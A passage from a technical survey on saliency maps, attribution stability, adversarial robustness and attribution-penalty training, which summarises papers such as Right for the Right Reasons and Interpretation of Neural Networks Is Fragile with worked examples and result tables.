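A random ranking has an average DiffROAR score of 0. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative when k was below 40%, so the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful for recognising the class than those with the smallest. Adversarially trained networks had positive scores, which rose with the size of the perturbations used in training. The contrast was weaker for small fully connected networks, since even the ordinary ones had positive scores on photographs of house numbers.

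Like ROAR, this test shows where the images contain information about the label, which is not necessarily what the original network used. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew which part of each image the networks used. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. Ordinary and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions.

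The gradients of ordinary networks still highlighted both blocks, while those of robust networks highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues suspected that the ordinary networks' gradients marked every place where a digit could appear, not just where it did. They call this feature leakage. When they put the digit in the top block of every image, the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted only that block, as the hypothesis predicted.

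A small calculation shows how leakage can arise and how robust training can prevent it. Let an image have five positions, one of which contains the signal: +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The remaining positions are 0. For the image (1,0,0,0,0), compare two scores:

| Score | Gradient | Score before the attack | Score after every position drops by 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the five values | (1,1,1,1,1) | 1 | −0.75 |
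| The same sum, but with each value moved 0.35 towards 0 and smaller values ignored | (1,0,0,0,0) | 0.65 | 0.30 |

Both scores classify every intact image correctly. The attack reverses the first score by adding a little false evidence at all five positions. The second score ignores small values, so it resists the attack, and its gradient marks only the signal. Shah and colleagues prove that a wide ordinary network with one hidden layer can have equal gradients at all positions that could contain the signal. In a matching experiment with perturbations of up to 0.35, adversarial training produced a network whose gradients singled out the position that contained the signal.

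The leaking gradients still measure sensitivity correctly. If a digit began to appear in the other block, an ordinary network's score would change. The gradients mislead only a reader who takes them as a list of what determined this prediction.

### Changes that leave the data

Srinivas and colleagues explain the clearer gradients by distinguishing two kinds of small change. Natural images occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel grids. An on-manifold change turns one plausible image into another, for example by bending a cat's ear slightly, while an off-manifold change adds something like static.

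They call a model off-manifold robust if static affects it much less than random changes do overall. The measure is the ratio

(average squared change in output from the off-manifold part of the noise) / (average squared change from all the noise)

For very small noise, this ratio equals the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold. If the manifold runs along the first axis and the gradient is (3,1), the off-manifold share is 1/(9+1) = 0.1. If a network barely responds to static, its gradient must therefore lie almost entirely along the manifold and look like a plausible change to the picture.

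Robust training has no explicit information about where the data manifold is, but Srinivas and colleagues suggest that the training data still leads it to remove the off-manifold part of the gradient first. A gradient penalty applies to both the on-manifold and off-manifold parts. Reducing the on-manifold part makes the classes harder to separate, whereas reducing the off-manifold part does not affect classification of real images.

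They tested this by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 to many degrees of robustness with several methods, including adversarial training. As a measure of clarity, they compared the gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model, a type of image generator, would change the picture to make it more likely. They found three regimes:

| Regime | Response to static | Response to plausible changes | Accuracy | Gradients |
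|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Strong | Moderate | High | Noisy |
| Intermediate robustness | Weak | Moderate | High | Clear |
| Excessive robustness | Weak | Weak | Low | Unclear |

Saliency maps are thus clearest at an intermediate level of robustness and become less clear beyond it. An unclear map can come from a network that is too easy to attack or from one that hardly responds to its input. In the extreme case, a classifier always gives the same answer, so no adversary can fool it and its map is blank.

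Srinivas and colleagues prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier for a dataset point only along the part of the image that carries information about the label. In their example of cats and dogs, this part is the animal, because they assume that the background is unrelated to the label. In the watermark data, the watermark is a spurious feature but does carry information about the label, so the theorem does not exclude it from the gradient.

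The favourable case is an experiment in which Srinivas and colleagues added a distractor, the letter "A", to MNIST images without linking it to the digit. Noise on the letter affected even an ordinary network less than noise on the digit did, and the difference was much greater for a robust network. They acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness, and that the diffusion model is only a stand-in for the best classifier.

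### Sparse maps

The kind of attack used in training also affects the map. Etmann and colleagues measured perturbations by their Euclidean length, but adversarial training more often limits the change to any single pixel. A linear classifier's distance to the boundary is then |⟨x,z⟩| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. For the image (3,4), the two measures favour different classifiers:

| Weights | Euclidean distance | Smallest change per pixel that reaches the boundary |
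|---|---|---|
| (3,4) | 5 | 3.57 |
| (1,0) | 3 | 3 |
| (0,1) | 4 | 4 |

The classifier most robust to the second kind of attack uses only the brighter pixel. Its map is sparse (most values are zero) and resembles the image less than the map of (3,4) does.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extend this idea to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They study a training objective that is closely related to adversarial training. As the data and the width of the network grow and the permitted perturbation shrinks at a suitable rate, they prove that the solutions approach a classifier with the lowest possible loss. Among such classifiers, training selects one that minimises

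average of Σᵢ |∂f/∂xᵢ| + α · complexity of f

The first term is the sum of the absolute gradients, a penalty that tends to set many values to exactly zero. This result explains why sparse maps appear even when sparsity isn't an explicit goal. However, it applies only to shallow networks in a limiting case, and a sparse map may still concentrate on the wrong feature.

Clearer gradients do not mean that a robust network recognises images the way people do. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main ways natural images vary with the main ways a network's recognised inputs vary. The overlap grew with robustness, but only from chance level to slightly above it. The clearer maps also may not appear outside image classification. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that adversarial training on other types of data can make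 a model's behaviour harder to explain and its explanations less faithful.

### Other attribution methods

Most of this evidence concerns plain gradients. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared nine attribution methods on 12 ImageNet networks. Five networks were trained normally, five adversarially, and two with AdvProp, which uses both unaltered and adversarial images. The study computed maps for each network on 2,000 photographs that the network classified correctly.

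Two of their tests measured how well the maps located the main object. Adversarially trained networks did significantly better than ordinary ones with gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients (IG) and a version of SHAP. There was no significant difference with CAM methods or with perturbation methods such as LIME and RISE. The clearer maps therefore seem to be a property of pixel gradients, and one could not tell a robust network from an ordinary one by Grad-CAM maps alone.

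Robust networks scored better than ordinary ones on deletion tests, where a low average probability is good, but worse on insertion tests, where a high one is good. Nourelahi and colleagues attribute this to the networks' confidence, which averaged 0.89 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.56 for the adversarially trained one. If both lose confidence at the same relative rate, the adversarially trained network gets a 37% lower deletion score even if its saliency map is no better.

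The AdvProp networks provide another test of the inference from clarity to robustness. These are the results for three versions of ResNet-50:

| Training | Accuracy on intact photographs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial | 56.3% | 36.1% |
| AdvProp, with five attack steps | 77.0% | 73.6% |

The AdvProp network was by far the most accurate under attack, but its attributions were no better than those of the adversarially trained network, and its gradient maps look noisier in the published example. Ranking the networks by the clarity of their maps would therefore give the wrong order for robustness. However, the AdvProp network's 73.6% accuracy under attack is surprisingly close to the accuracy on intact photographs, so a stronger attack might reduce its lead.

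### Attribution stability

An adversary can also attack the map instead of the prediction. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, made barely noticeable changes to photographs. The predicted class stayed the same, but gradient saliency, IG and DeepLIFT highlighted very different pixels. A doctor who relied on such a map might look at the wrong part of an X-ray even though the model's diagnosis was correct.

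Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) give a geometric explanation in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*. Inputs with the same score form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. Moving along the surface leaves the score unchanged but turns the gradient quickly if the surface is sharply curved. For example, a step of 0.05 turns the gradient by 0.3 degrees on a circle of radius 10, but by 29 degrees on a circle of radius 0.1.

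Their bound makes this precise. Let n be the gradient scaled to length 1, d the distance between two points p and q along the surface, and κ the largest curvature nearby. Then

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ κ · d ≤ β · C · d

The constant C depends on the network's weights, and β describes how sharply its activation functions bend. A ReLU has a kink, which corresponds to an infinite β. Dombrowski and colleagues propose replacing it with a rounded version, softplus, when computing the explanation:

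softplus(t) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βt))

The prediction still comes from the original network. A smaller β gives a rounder function and a more stable map.

The kink in the watermark model shows the effect on the size of the gradient. The table gives the gradient for the watermark, which is always the same as for the animal:

| Activation function | At (0.49, 0.49) | At (0.51, 0.51) | At (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
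| ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

Between the first two inputs, the score rises only from 0.98 to 1, but the original gradient drops from 1 to 0. With β = 5, the gradient drops by only 0.05. With β = 1, the watermark becomes visible at (1,1), where saturation had hidden it. But the smoothed map describes a different function. The softened model with β = 1 gives (1,1) a score of 0.69 instead of 1.

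Dombrowski and colleagues also show that for a single ReLU unit, this smoothing has the same effect as averaging gradients over a particular kind of noise. SmoothGrad can therefore make maps more stable for much the same reason, but it needs dozens of backward passes instead of one.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a similar bound for a model with a single layer, f(x) = H(⟨w,x⟩):

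change in the gradient ≤ max|H″| · ‖w‖² · change in the input

For the softened watermark model with β = 5, the bound on the change between (0.49, 0.49) and (0.51, 0.51) is 0.071, almost exactly the actual change. The bound for IG also depends on the slope of H and the distance from the baseline.

One might expect adversarial training to stabilise the maps, since it makes the output less sensitive. Bhusal and colleagues found a mixed result. They compared ordinary networks, adversarially trained networks, and adversarially trained networks with an added layer that blurs an early set of feature maps. The Gini index measures sparsity and is higher when a few pixels hold most of the attribution. Relative output stability (ROS) compares the change in the map with the change in the class scores, and lower is better. For gradient saliency they obtained:

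| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Gini | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ROS | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gini | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | ROS | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Gini | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette | ROS | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and steadier when random noise was added to the image, but it worsened ROS on all three datasets. Blurring reversed part of this deterioration, though hardly any on CIFAR-10. Part of the deterioration may come from how ROS is calculated. If training halves the change in the class scores but reduces the change in the map by only a third, the ratio of map change to score change rises by a third even though the map has become steadier.

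In one study, 65 participants rated the maps from the blurred networks as more sufficient and more trustworthy, but their ratings do not show whether the maps were faithful. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) makes the related point that a very stable map may still highlight a misleading region.

A model can also have a stable saliency map without making robust predictions. The classifier that averages 10,000 weak features is linear, so its gradient map is the same for every input, including adversarial ones. Yet moving each feature by 0.06 makes almost all its predictions wrong.

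### Certified stability

Experiments can show that known attacks fail to change a map, but a better attack may succeed. A certificate guarantees that no change below a certain size can do so. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adapts a technique that researchers first used to certify predictions. Randomised smoothing runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, it cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

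R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, a probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.32 and a probability of 0.99 gives 0.58.

To apply this to attributions, the paper treats the map as a segmentation, in which every pixel gets a label such as "important" or "unimportant". It then takes a separate vote over the noisy copies for each pixel and gives each pixel its own certificate. Earlier work certified only a bound for the whole map, which is hard to interpret.

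The guaranteed distances are small for large images. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, so a change with a Euclidean distance of 0.58, spread evenly over them, alters each by only 0.0015, less than half a step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed map, not to the original network's map.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, certify a different property: whether a prediction based only on the features an attribution selects as important stays the same when some of the hidden features are revealed. Earlier certificates required this for every possible addition up to a certain number of features, which worked only with heavily smoothed classifiers and often gave weak guarantees. Jin and colleagues instead estimate the probability that a random addition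 leaves the prediction unchanged, which they call soft stability.

Estimating the true probability to within 0.1 with 90% confidence takes about 150 random samples (log(2/0.1) / (2 · 0.1²)), however large the network is. The method works with any attribution and needs no access to the weights.

As with Extremal Perturbations, either feature of the watermark model satisfies the certificate by itself. The certificate confirms that the selected feature is enough for the prediction, but it can't show that the other feature would also be enough.

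### Helping people to find failures

Attributions can also help people who attack a model to improve it. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a text classifier to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt. They paid contractors to write continuations with injuries that the classifier would miss, then trained it on these failures.

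Some contractors used a tool that highlighted the tokens (words or parts of words) with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements. A contractor could see which word gave an injury away and try a less obvious one. The average time to find one failure was:

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
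| After adversarial training | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

The tool cut the contractors' time by 35% before adversarial training and by 41% afterwards. These figures cover the highlighting and the suggestions together, so they do not show how much the attributions contributed. As in the search for spurious features, the highlighting does not have to be faithful, because the contractors test each attempt on the classifier.

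Finding failures takes mainly human labour, and more of it as the classifier improves. Even with the tool, finding a thousand failures of the improved classifier at 26 minutes each would take about 430 hours, twice as long as for the original.

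## Training a model by its attributions

If an attribution suggests that a model relies on a watermark, a developer can try to reduce that reliance by penalising the watermark's attribution during training. This also tests whether the attribution measures real reliance. If it does, lowering it should make predictions less sensitive to changes in the watermark. If the attribution falls but predictions stay just as sensitive, it was measuring something other than reliance.

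### A penalty on forbidden features

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, ask a person to mark the features that should not matter. The mask A is 1 for a forbidden feature and 0 for any other. Training then minimises

prediction error + λ₁ · Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ · ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log pₙₖ)² + λ₂ · Σ θ²

Here n indexes the training examples, i the features and k the classes. The predicted probability that example n belongs to class k is pₙₖ, and θ is the set of network weights. The second term penalises gradients inside the mask, and the third is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The method doesn't reward large gradients on permitted features, because nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

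Ross and colleagues use log probabilities because they worked best in practice, and the two-class case may explain why. If s is the difference between the two class scores, the gradient of one class's probability p is p(1−p) times the gradient of s, while the gradient of the summed log probabilities is (1−2p) times the gradient of s. At p = 0.99 these factors are 0.0099 and −0.98, so using logarithms keeps the penalty from nearly vanishing when the network is confident.

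Their main image test, Decoy MNIST, puts a small grey square in a random corner of every handwritten digit. The square's shade depends on the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in testing. With the penalty on the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level the network reached on unaltered digits. The penalty had evidently made the network's predictions depend less on the squares.

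In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues used the penalty to change which rule a network learned. They made tiny coloured images that could be classified by either of two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. Networks always learned the corner rule under ordinary training, but learned the top-row rule when a penalty was applied to the corners. This took about 1,000 annotated images, 5% of the dataset, or only 50 if every training batch included some of them.

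Choosing λ₁ is difficult because developers normally tune such settings on held-out data, and if those data contain the same spurious feature, a model that uses it will score better. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the prediction error are similar in size.

### How a model can escape the penalty

In the watermark model, min(1, c+w), the penalty has no effect on a stamped photograph of the animal, however large λ₁ is, because the model is saturated at (1,1) and the gradient for w is 0. Taking logarithms doesn't help, because it only rescales the zero gradient. The model still gives a stamped empty landscape a score of 1.

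The penalty does act on the empty picture, (0,0), where the gradient for w is 1, but only if the mask covers the corner in pictures without a watermark. An annotator who marks only visible watermarks would leave those pictures unmarked.

Even a complete set of masks leaves a way out. Compare the watermark model with a steeper one:

g(c,w) = min(1, max(0, 2(c+w) − 0.5))

The two models give the same scores at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), but g is flat around (0,0) and (1,1). If the training data contain only those two kinds of picture, training could reduce the penalty to zero by moving the slope to inputs in between. The attribution would vanish, but the model would still detect the animal in every stamped landscape.

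### Penalising the worst gradient nearby

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, make this escape harder. Their method penalises the largest masked gradient in a neighbourhood of each example:

prediction error + λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖ over all ξ with ‖ξ‖ < ε

The mask m marks the forbidden features, and the search changes only those. With changes of up to 0.5, the two models compare as follows:

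| Model | Example | Gradient for w at the example | Largest gradient for w nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, c+w) | (1,1) | 0 | 0 |
| min(1, c+w) | (0,0) | 1 | 1 |
| g | (1,1) | 0 | 0 |
| g | (0,0) | 0 | 2 |

The new penalty penalizes g at the empty picture, where the original did not. It still fails to penalize g at (1,1), because the animal alone keeps the score at 1 regardless of the watermark.

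Finding the true maximum is intractable for large networks, so there are three approximations. The random version samples changes and keeps the worst, and the adversarial version uses gradient steps to search for a bad change. The certified version passes an interval of inputs through the network to get an upper bound on the maximum. Their formulas measure how much the gradient changes rather than how large it is. As written, they would not penalise f = w, whose gradient is 1 everywhere, so they do not quite match the stated objective.

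Ghitu and colleagues tested the method on six datasets. Three have planted features: Decoy MNIST, a similar set of skin images (Decoy DERM), and film reviews in which the word "spielberg" or "jonah" reveals the label during training (Decoy IMDB). The other three are ISIC (skin-lesion photographs in which about half the benign cases show a coloured patch), microscope images of plants, and Salient ImageNet. The next table gives worst-group accuracy, which is the model's lowest accuracy on any predefined group of test examples. The "combined" column shows results for Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty used together with the penalty on changes in the output that Heo and colleagues proposed in 2023.

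| Dataset | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | Combined | Random | Adversarial | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 22.4% | 85.4% | 88.1% | 88.9% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Decoy DERM | 48.4% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 69.5% | 70.5% | 78.1% |
| Decoy IMDB | 0.1% | 64.7% | – | 74.0% | 83.0% | – |
| ISIC | 51.7% | 63.0% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 66.7% | 71.5% |
| Plant | 52.5% | 64.8% | 76.0% | 66.5% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

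On Salient ImageNet, the adversarial version raised a measure of relative sensitivity to core features from 48.5 to 68.5, and accuracy stayed at 99.1%.

The gains are uneven. On Decoy DERM, the random and adversarial versions did no better than a gradient penalty smoothed over noise, which reached 70.8%. On ISIC, the certified version beat the combined method by 0.6 points, with a standard deviation of 9.2 between runs, and the adversarial version did worse than both. On the plant images, the random version's result varied by 29 points, and its average accuracy was lower than that of ordinary training.

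ISIC also has no separate group for the most worrying case, cancers with a patch. A model that takes the patch as a sign of a benign lesion would miss these cancers. The three groups in ISIC are benign lesions with a patch, benign lesions without one, and cancers.

### Did the model drop the spurious feature?

Higher accuracy does not show how the model achieved it. Ghitu and colleagues therefore computed how far the gradient could vary when the masked features change, and did the same for core features. Lower values mean a steadier response:

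| Dataset | Spurious, ordinary | Spurious, certified | Core, ordinary | Core, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 497 | 0.93 | 332 | 39 |
| Decoy DERM | 6,742 | 1.30 | 7,919 | 454 |
| ISIC | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.07 |
| Plant | 4,011 | 89 | 4,411 | 98 |

On Decoy MNIST and Decoy DERM, the two image datasets with a planted spurious feature, the certified version reduced the network's response to that feature far more than its response to core features, which still fell by factors of 8 and 17 respectively. On the plant images, both responses fell by about 98%, so the network became smoother everywhere rather than less dependent on the background in particular. On ISIC, both roughly doubled, yet worst-group accuracy rose. The measure also favours the certified version, which is trained on the same kind of bound.

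The drawback is clearer with Ross and colleagues' penalty on ISIC. It reduced the figure for spurious features from 0.42 to 0.002, but the network achieved this by responding weakly to all features. The figure for core features fell just as far, and average accuracy dropped from 82.0% to 72.5%.

Weight decay complicates the test further. Ghitu and colleagues first removed masks while keeping weight decay at its tuned strength, and the worst-group accuracy of the methods that used it hardly changed. On Decoy MNIST, accuracy depended mostly on the strength of the weight decay. Some of the improvement over ordinary training, which used no weight decay, may therefore have nothing to do with attributions. Ross and colleagues avoided this problem in their original comparison because they used the same weight decay with and without the penalty.

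The certified version provides better evidence that the masked gradients matter. On Decoy MNIST, it worked without weight decay and failed only when no masks remained. Moving the masks to the wrong place also lowered accuracy, especially on Decoy DERM. General smoothing would not explain this drop.

### The need for masks

These methods require someone to identify the spurious feature first so that it can be masked. Ghitu and colleagues report that masks on 20% of the training examples can be enough. They probably overstate how badly the older methods cope with missing masks, because in that comparison they weakened the weight decay in proportion to the number of masks.

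The accuracy of the masks matters more than their number. Enlarged masks did the most harm because they also suppressed core features, while masks that were too small did little. If a watermark is stamped across the animal, any mask large enough to cover the watermark would also mark part of the animal as off limits.

Ross and colleagues also tried to avoid annotation. They trained a network, masked the features with the largest gradients, trained another network under that mask, and repeated the process. A person then chooses the model that looks right instead of identifying the spurious pixels, but could miss a saturated watermark in either task. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already reached normal accuracy, although in some cases a later one began to use the grey squares again.

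Suppressing some spurious features during training can also make a model rely more on the others, as Li and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, which Ghitu and colleagues cite. If the agency's photographs also have a distinctive border, penalizing the model for using the watermark might make it rely on the border instead.

### Repairs that need no attribution

Heo and colleagues' penalty needs the same masks but no attribution. It limits how much the output can change when the masked features change. Used alone in Ghitu and colleagues' experiments, it did slightly worse than the gradient penalty on Decoy MNIST and Decoy DERM, but better on ISIC (69.6% against 63.0%) and the plant images (72.4% against 64.8%). The plant results varied by more than 20 points between runs, so neither gradients nor the model's own output is clearly the better training signal.

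An even simpler way to repair a model that relies on a watermark is to stamp the watermark on half of the empty landscapes, keep their labels, and retrain. This directly penalises a high score at (0,1), the input that the gradient penalty can miss. Ross and colleagues object that such edits require a separate procedure for each domain. That is a minor problem for a watermark, but a much bigger one for the faint differences between two hospitals' scanners.

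Another approach gives more weight to examples that break the usual pattern. Ghitu and colleagues mention methods of this kind but do not test them against their own. In the watermark data, the useful examples are stamped landscapes, since the model already classifies unstamped animals correctly. If 5 of 1,000 landscapes had a stamp, balancing the two groups would mean giving each stamped landscape 199 times the weight of an unstamped one. If none had a stamp, reweighting would not help. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data needs the same kind of examples, whereas an attribution penalty can at least be applied without them.

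### Stable attributions and adversarial training

The same idea can serve adversarial robustness, where there is no particular feature to forbid. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, penalise the attribution of a change in the loss. For each training image x, an adversary looks for a nearby x′ that makes the attributions large:

L(x) + λ · max s(IG(x, x′)) over all x′ near x

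IG(x, x′) contains the Integrated Gradients of the loss L along the line from x to x′, and s measures their size. These attributions add up to L(x′) − L(x) by completeness. If s is their sum and λ is 1, the objective becomes the largest loss near x, which is the same quantity that adversarial training minimizes.

Summing attributions lets positive and negative values cancel. If two pixels get +3 and −3, the sum is 0. The loss has not changed, so adversarial training does not penalize the perturbation, even though it changes the map a great deal. Summing absolute values gives 6. Chen and colleagues prove that the two sums give the same objective for one-layer networks with standard losses when the perturbation limit applies to each pixel separately, because the worst adversary then moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss and nothing cancels. They also show that approximating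 IG with a single point turns the objective into a penalty on all input gradients, much like Ross and colleagues' penalty with everything masked.

Their stronger version combines the sum with the absolute values. The table compares it with adversarial training, where "overlap" is the share of the most important pixels that stay the same when an adversary attacks the map:

| Dataset | Accuracy under attack: adversarial training | Accuracy under attack: combined version | Overlap: adversarial training | Overlap: combined version |
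|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.5% | 88.2% | 62.6% | 72.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 73.0% | 70.3% | 46.1% | 72.1% |
| Traffic signs | 83.2% | 77.1% | 68.9% | 74.0% |
| Flowers | 41.9% | 47.1% | 55.9% | 66.3% |

The maps became more stable on all four datasets, but predictions became less robust on three. Prediction robustness improved only on the flower dataset, where the gain amounts to just seven of 136 test images. The penalty was also hard to reduce during training. In the version that uses only absolute values, it remained at 10 to 20 on MNIST when the ordinary loss was about 1.

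Chen and colleagues suggest that stable attributions might also help remove spurious correlations, reasoning that a model could not reliably attribute its predictions to such correlations. They do not test this, and the model f = w is a counterexample, because its gradient never changes.

### How strong was the attack?

Training on gradients can make robustness harder to evaluate, since most attacks use gradients to decide how to change the input. An attack that followed the gradient of g from (0,0) would not move, although raising w to 0.5 lifts the score from 0 to 0.5. A model can therefore appear robust under a weak attack only because the gradient at the starting input doesn't reveal how to change the score.

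*Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (Sarkar, Gali and colleagues, 2021) collects CIFAR-10 results that show how large the error can be. FGSM changes the image in one step, PGD takes several smaller steps, and AutoAttack combines several strong attacks. JARN trains a network's gradients to resemble the image. Sarkar and colleagues' own method trains them to match the saliency map of a second network, then gradually confines them to the top half of that map's pixels.

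| Training | FGSM | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 56.2% | 55.5% | 45.9% | 44.0% |
| JARN | 67.2% | 50.0% | 15.5% | 0.3% |
| Sarkar and colleagues' method | 67.8% | 63.8% | 59.6% | 54.7% |

JARN appears more robust than adversarial training under FGSM, but it loses almost all of its robustness under AutoAttack. The last row suggests that training on saliency maps can produce robustness that survives stronger attacks, though this result comes from the paper that proposed the method.

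Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian (2020), in *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness*, use saliency maps to alter the training images instead of the loss. They approximate an adversarial attack by shifting each image against its saliency map, then train the model on the shifted images. Bounding boxes that come with a dataset can replace the saliency maps. Mangla et al. report better adversarial robustness on four datasets.

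The most recent of these methods, *Explainability-Guided Defense* (Wang, Nayyem and colleagues, January 2026), combines several repairs. It starts with an ordinary ResNet-18 and uses LIME to flag features as spurious. A feature is flagged if it has a high attribution that a reference network does not support, if its gradient is large, or if its attribution varies under small changes. The method then blanks out the flagged features, penalises their gradients, adds FGSM adversarial training, and repeats the cycle.

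| Dataset and attack | Original network | Refined network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 54.3% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 22.0% | 50.1% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, ε = 0.01 | 44.1% | 71.4% |
| CIFAR-100, FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 11.4% | 24.6% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD, ε = 0.01 | 23.1% | 42.0% |

These figures do not show that LIME helped. Only the refined network had adversarial training, which would be expected to produce a large gain on its own, and the published results include no network with adversarial training alone. They also omit the number of PGD steps and any AutoAttack result, so it is unclear whether the robustness would hold up against stronger attacks, as adversarial training's mostly does in Sarkar and colleagues' comparison, or disappear as JARN's does.

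The refined network's results on CIFAR-10-C, which adds noise, blur and weather effects to the CIFAR-10 images, are hard to explain. It averaged 87.2% under FGSM with ε = 0.01, almost 15 points higher than on the original images under the same nominal attack.

The paper's theoretical bound also understates what an adversary can do. It leaves out the flagged features once their gradients are small, but an adversary can still use them. If 1,000 flagged pixel values each have a gradient of 0.01, moving all of them by 0.03 changes the score by 0.3, and the bound includes none of this change.
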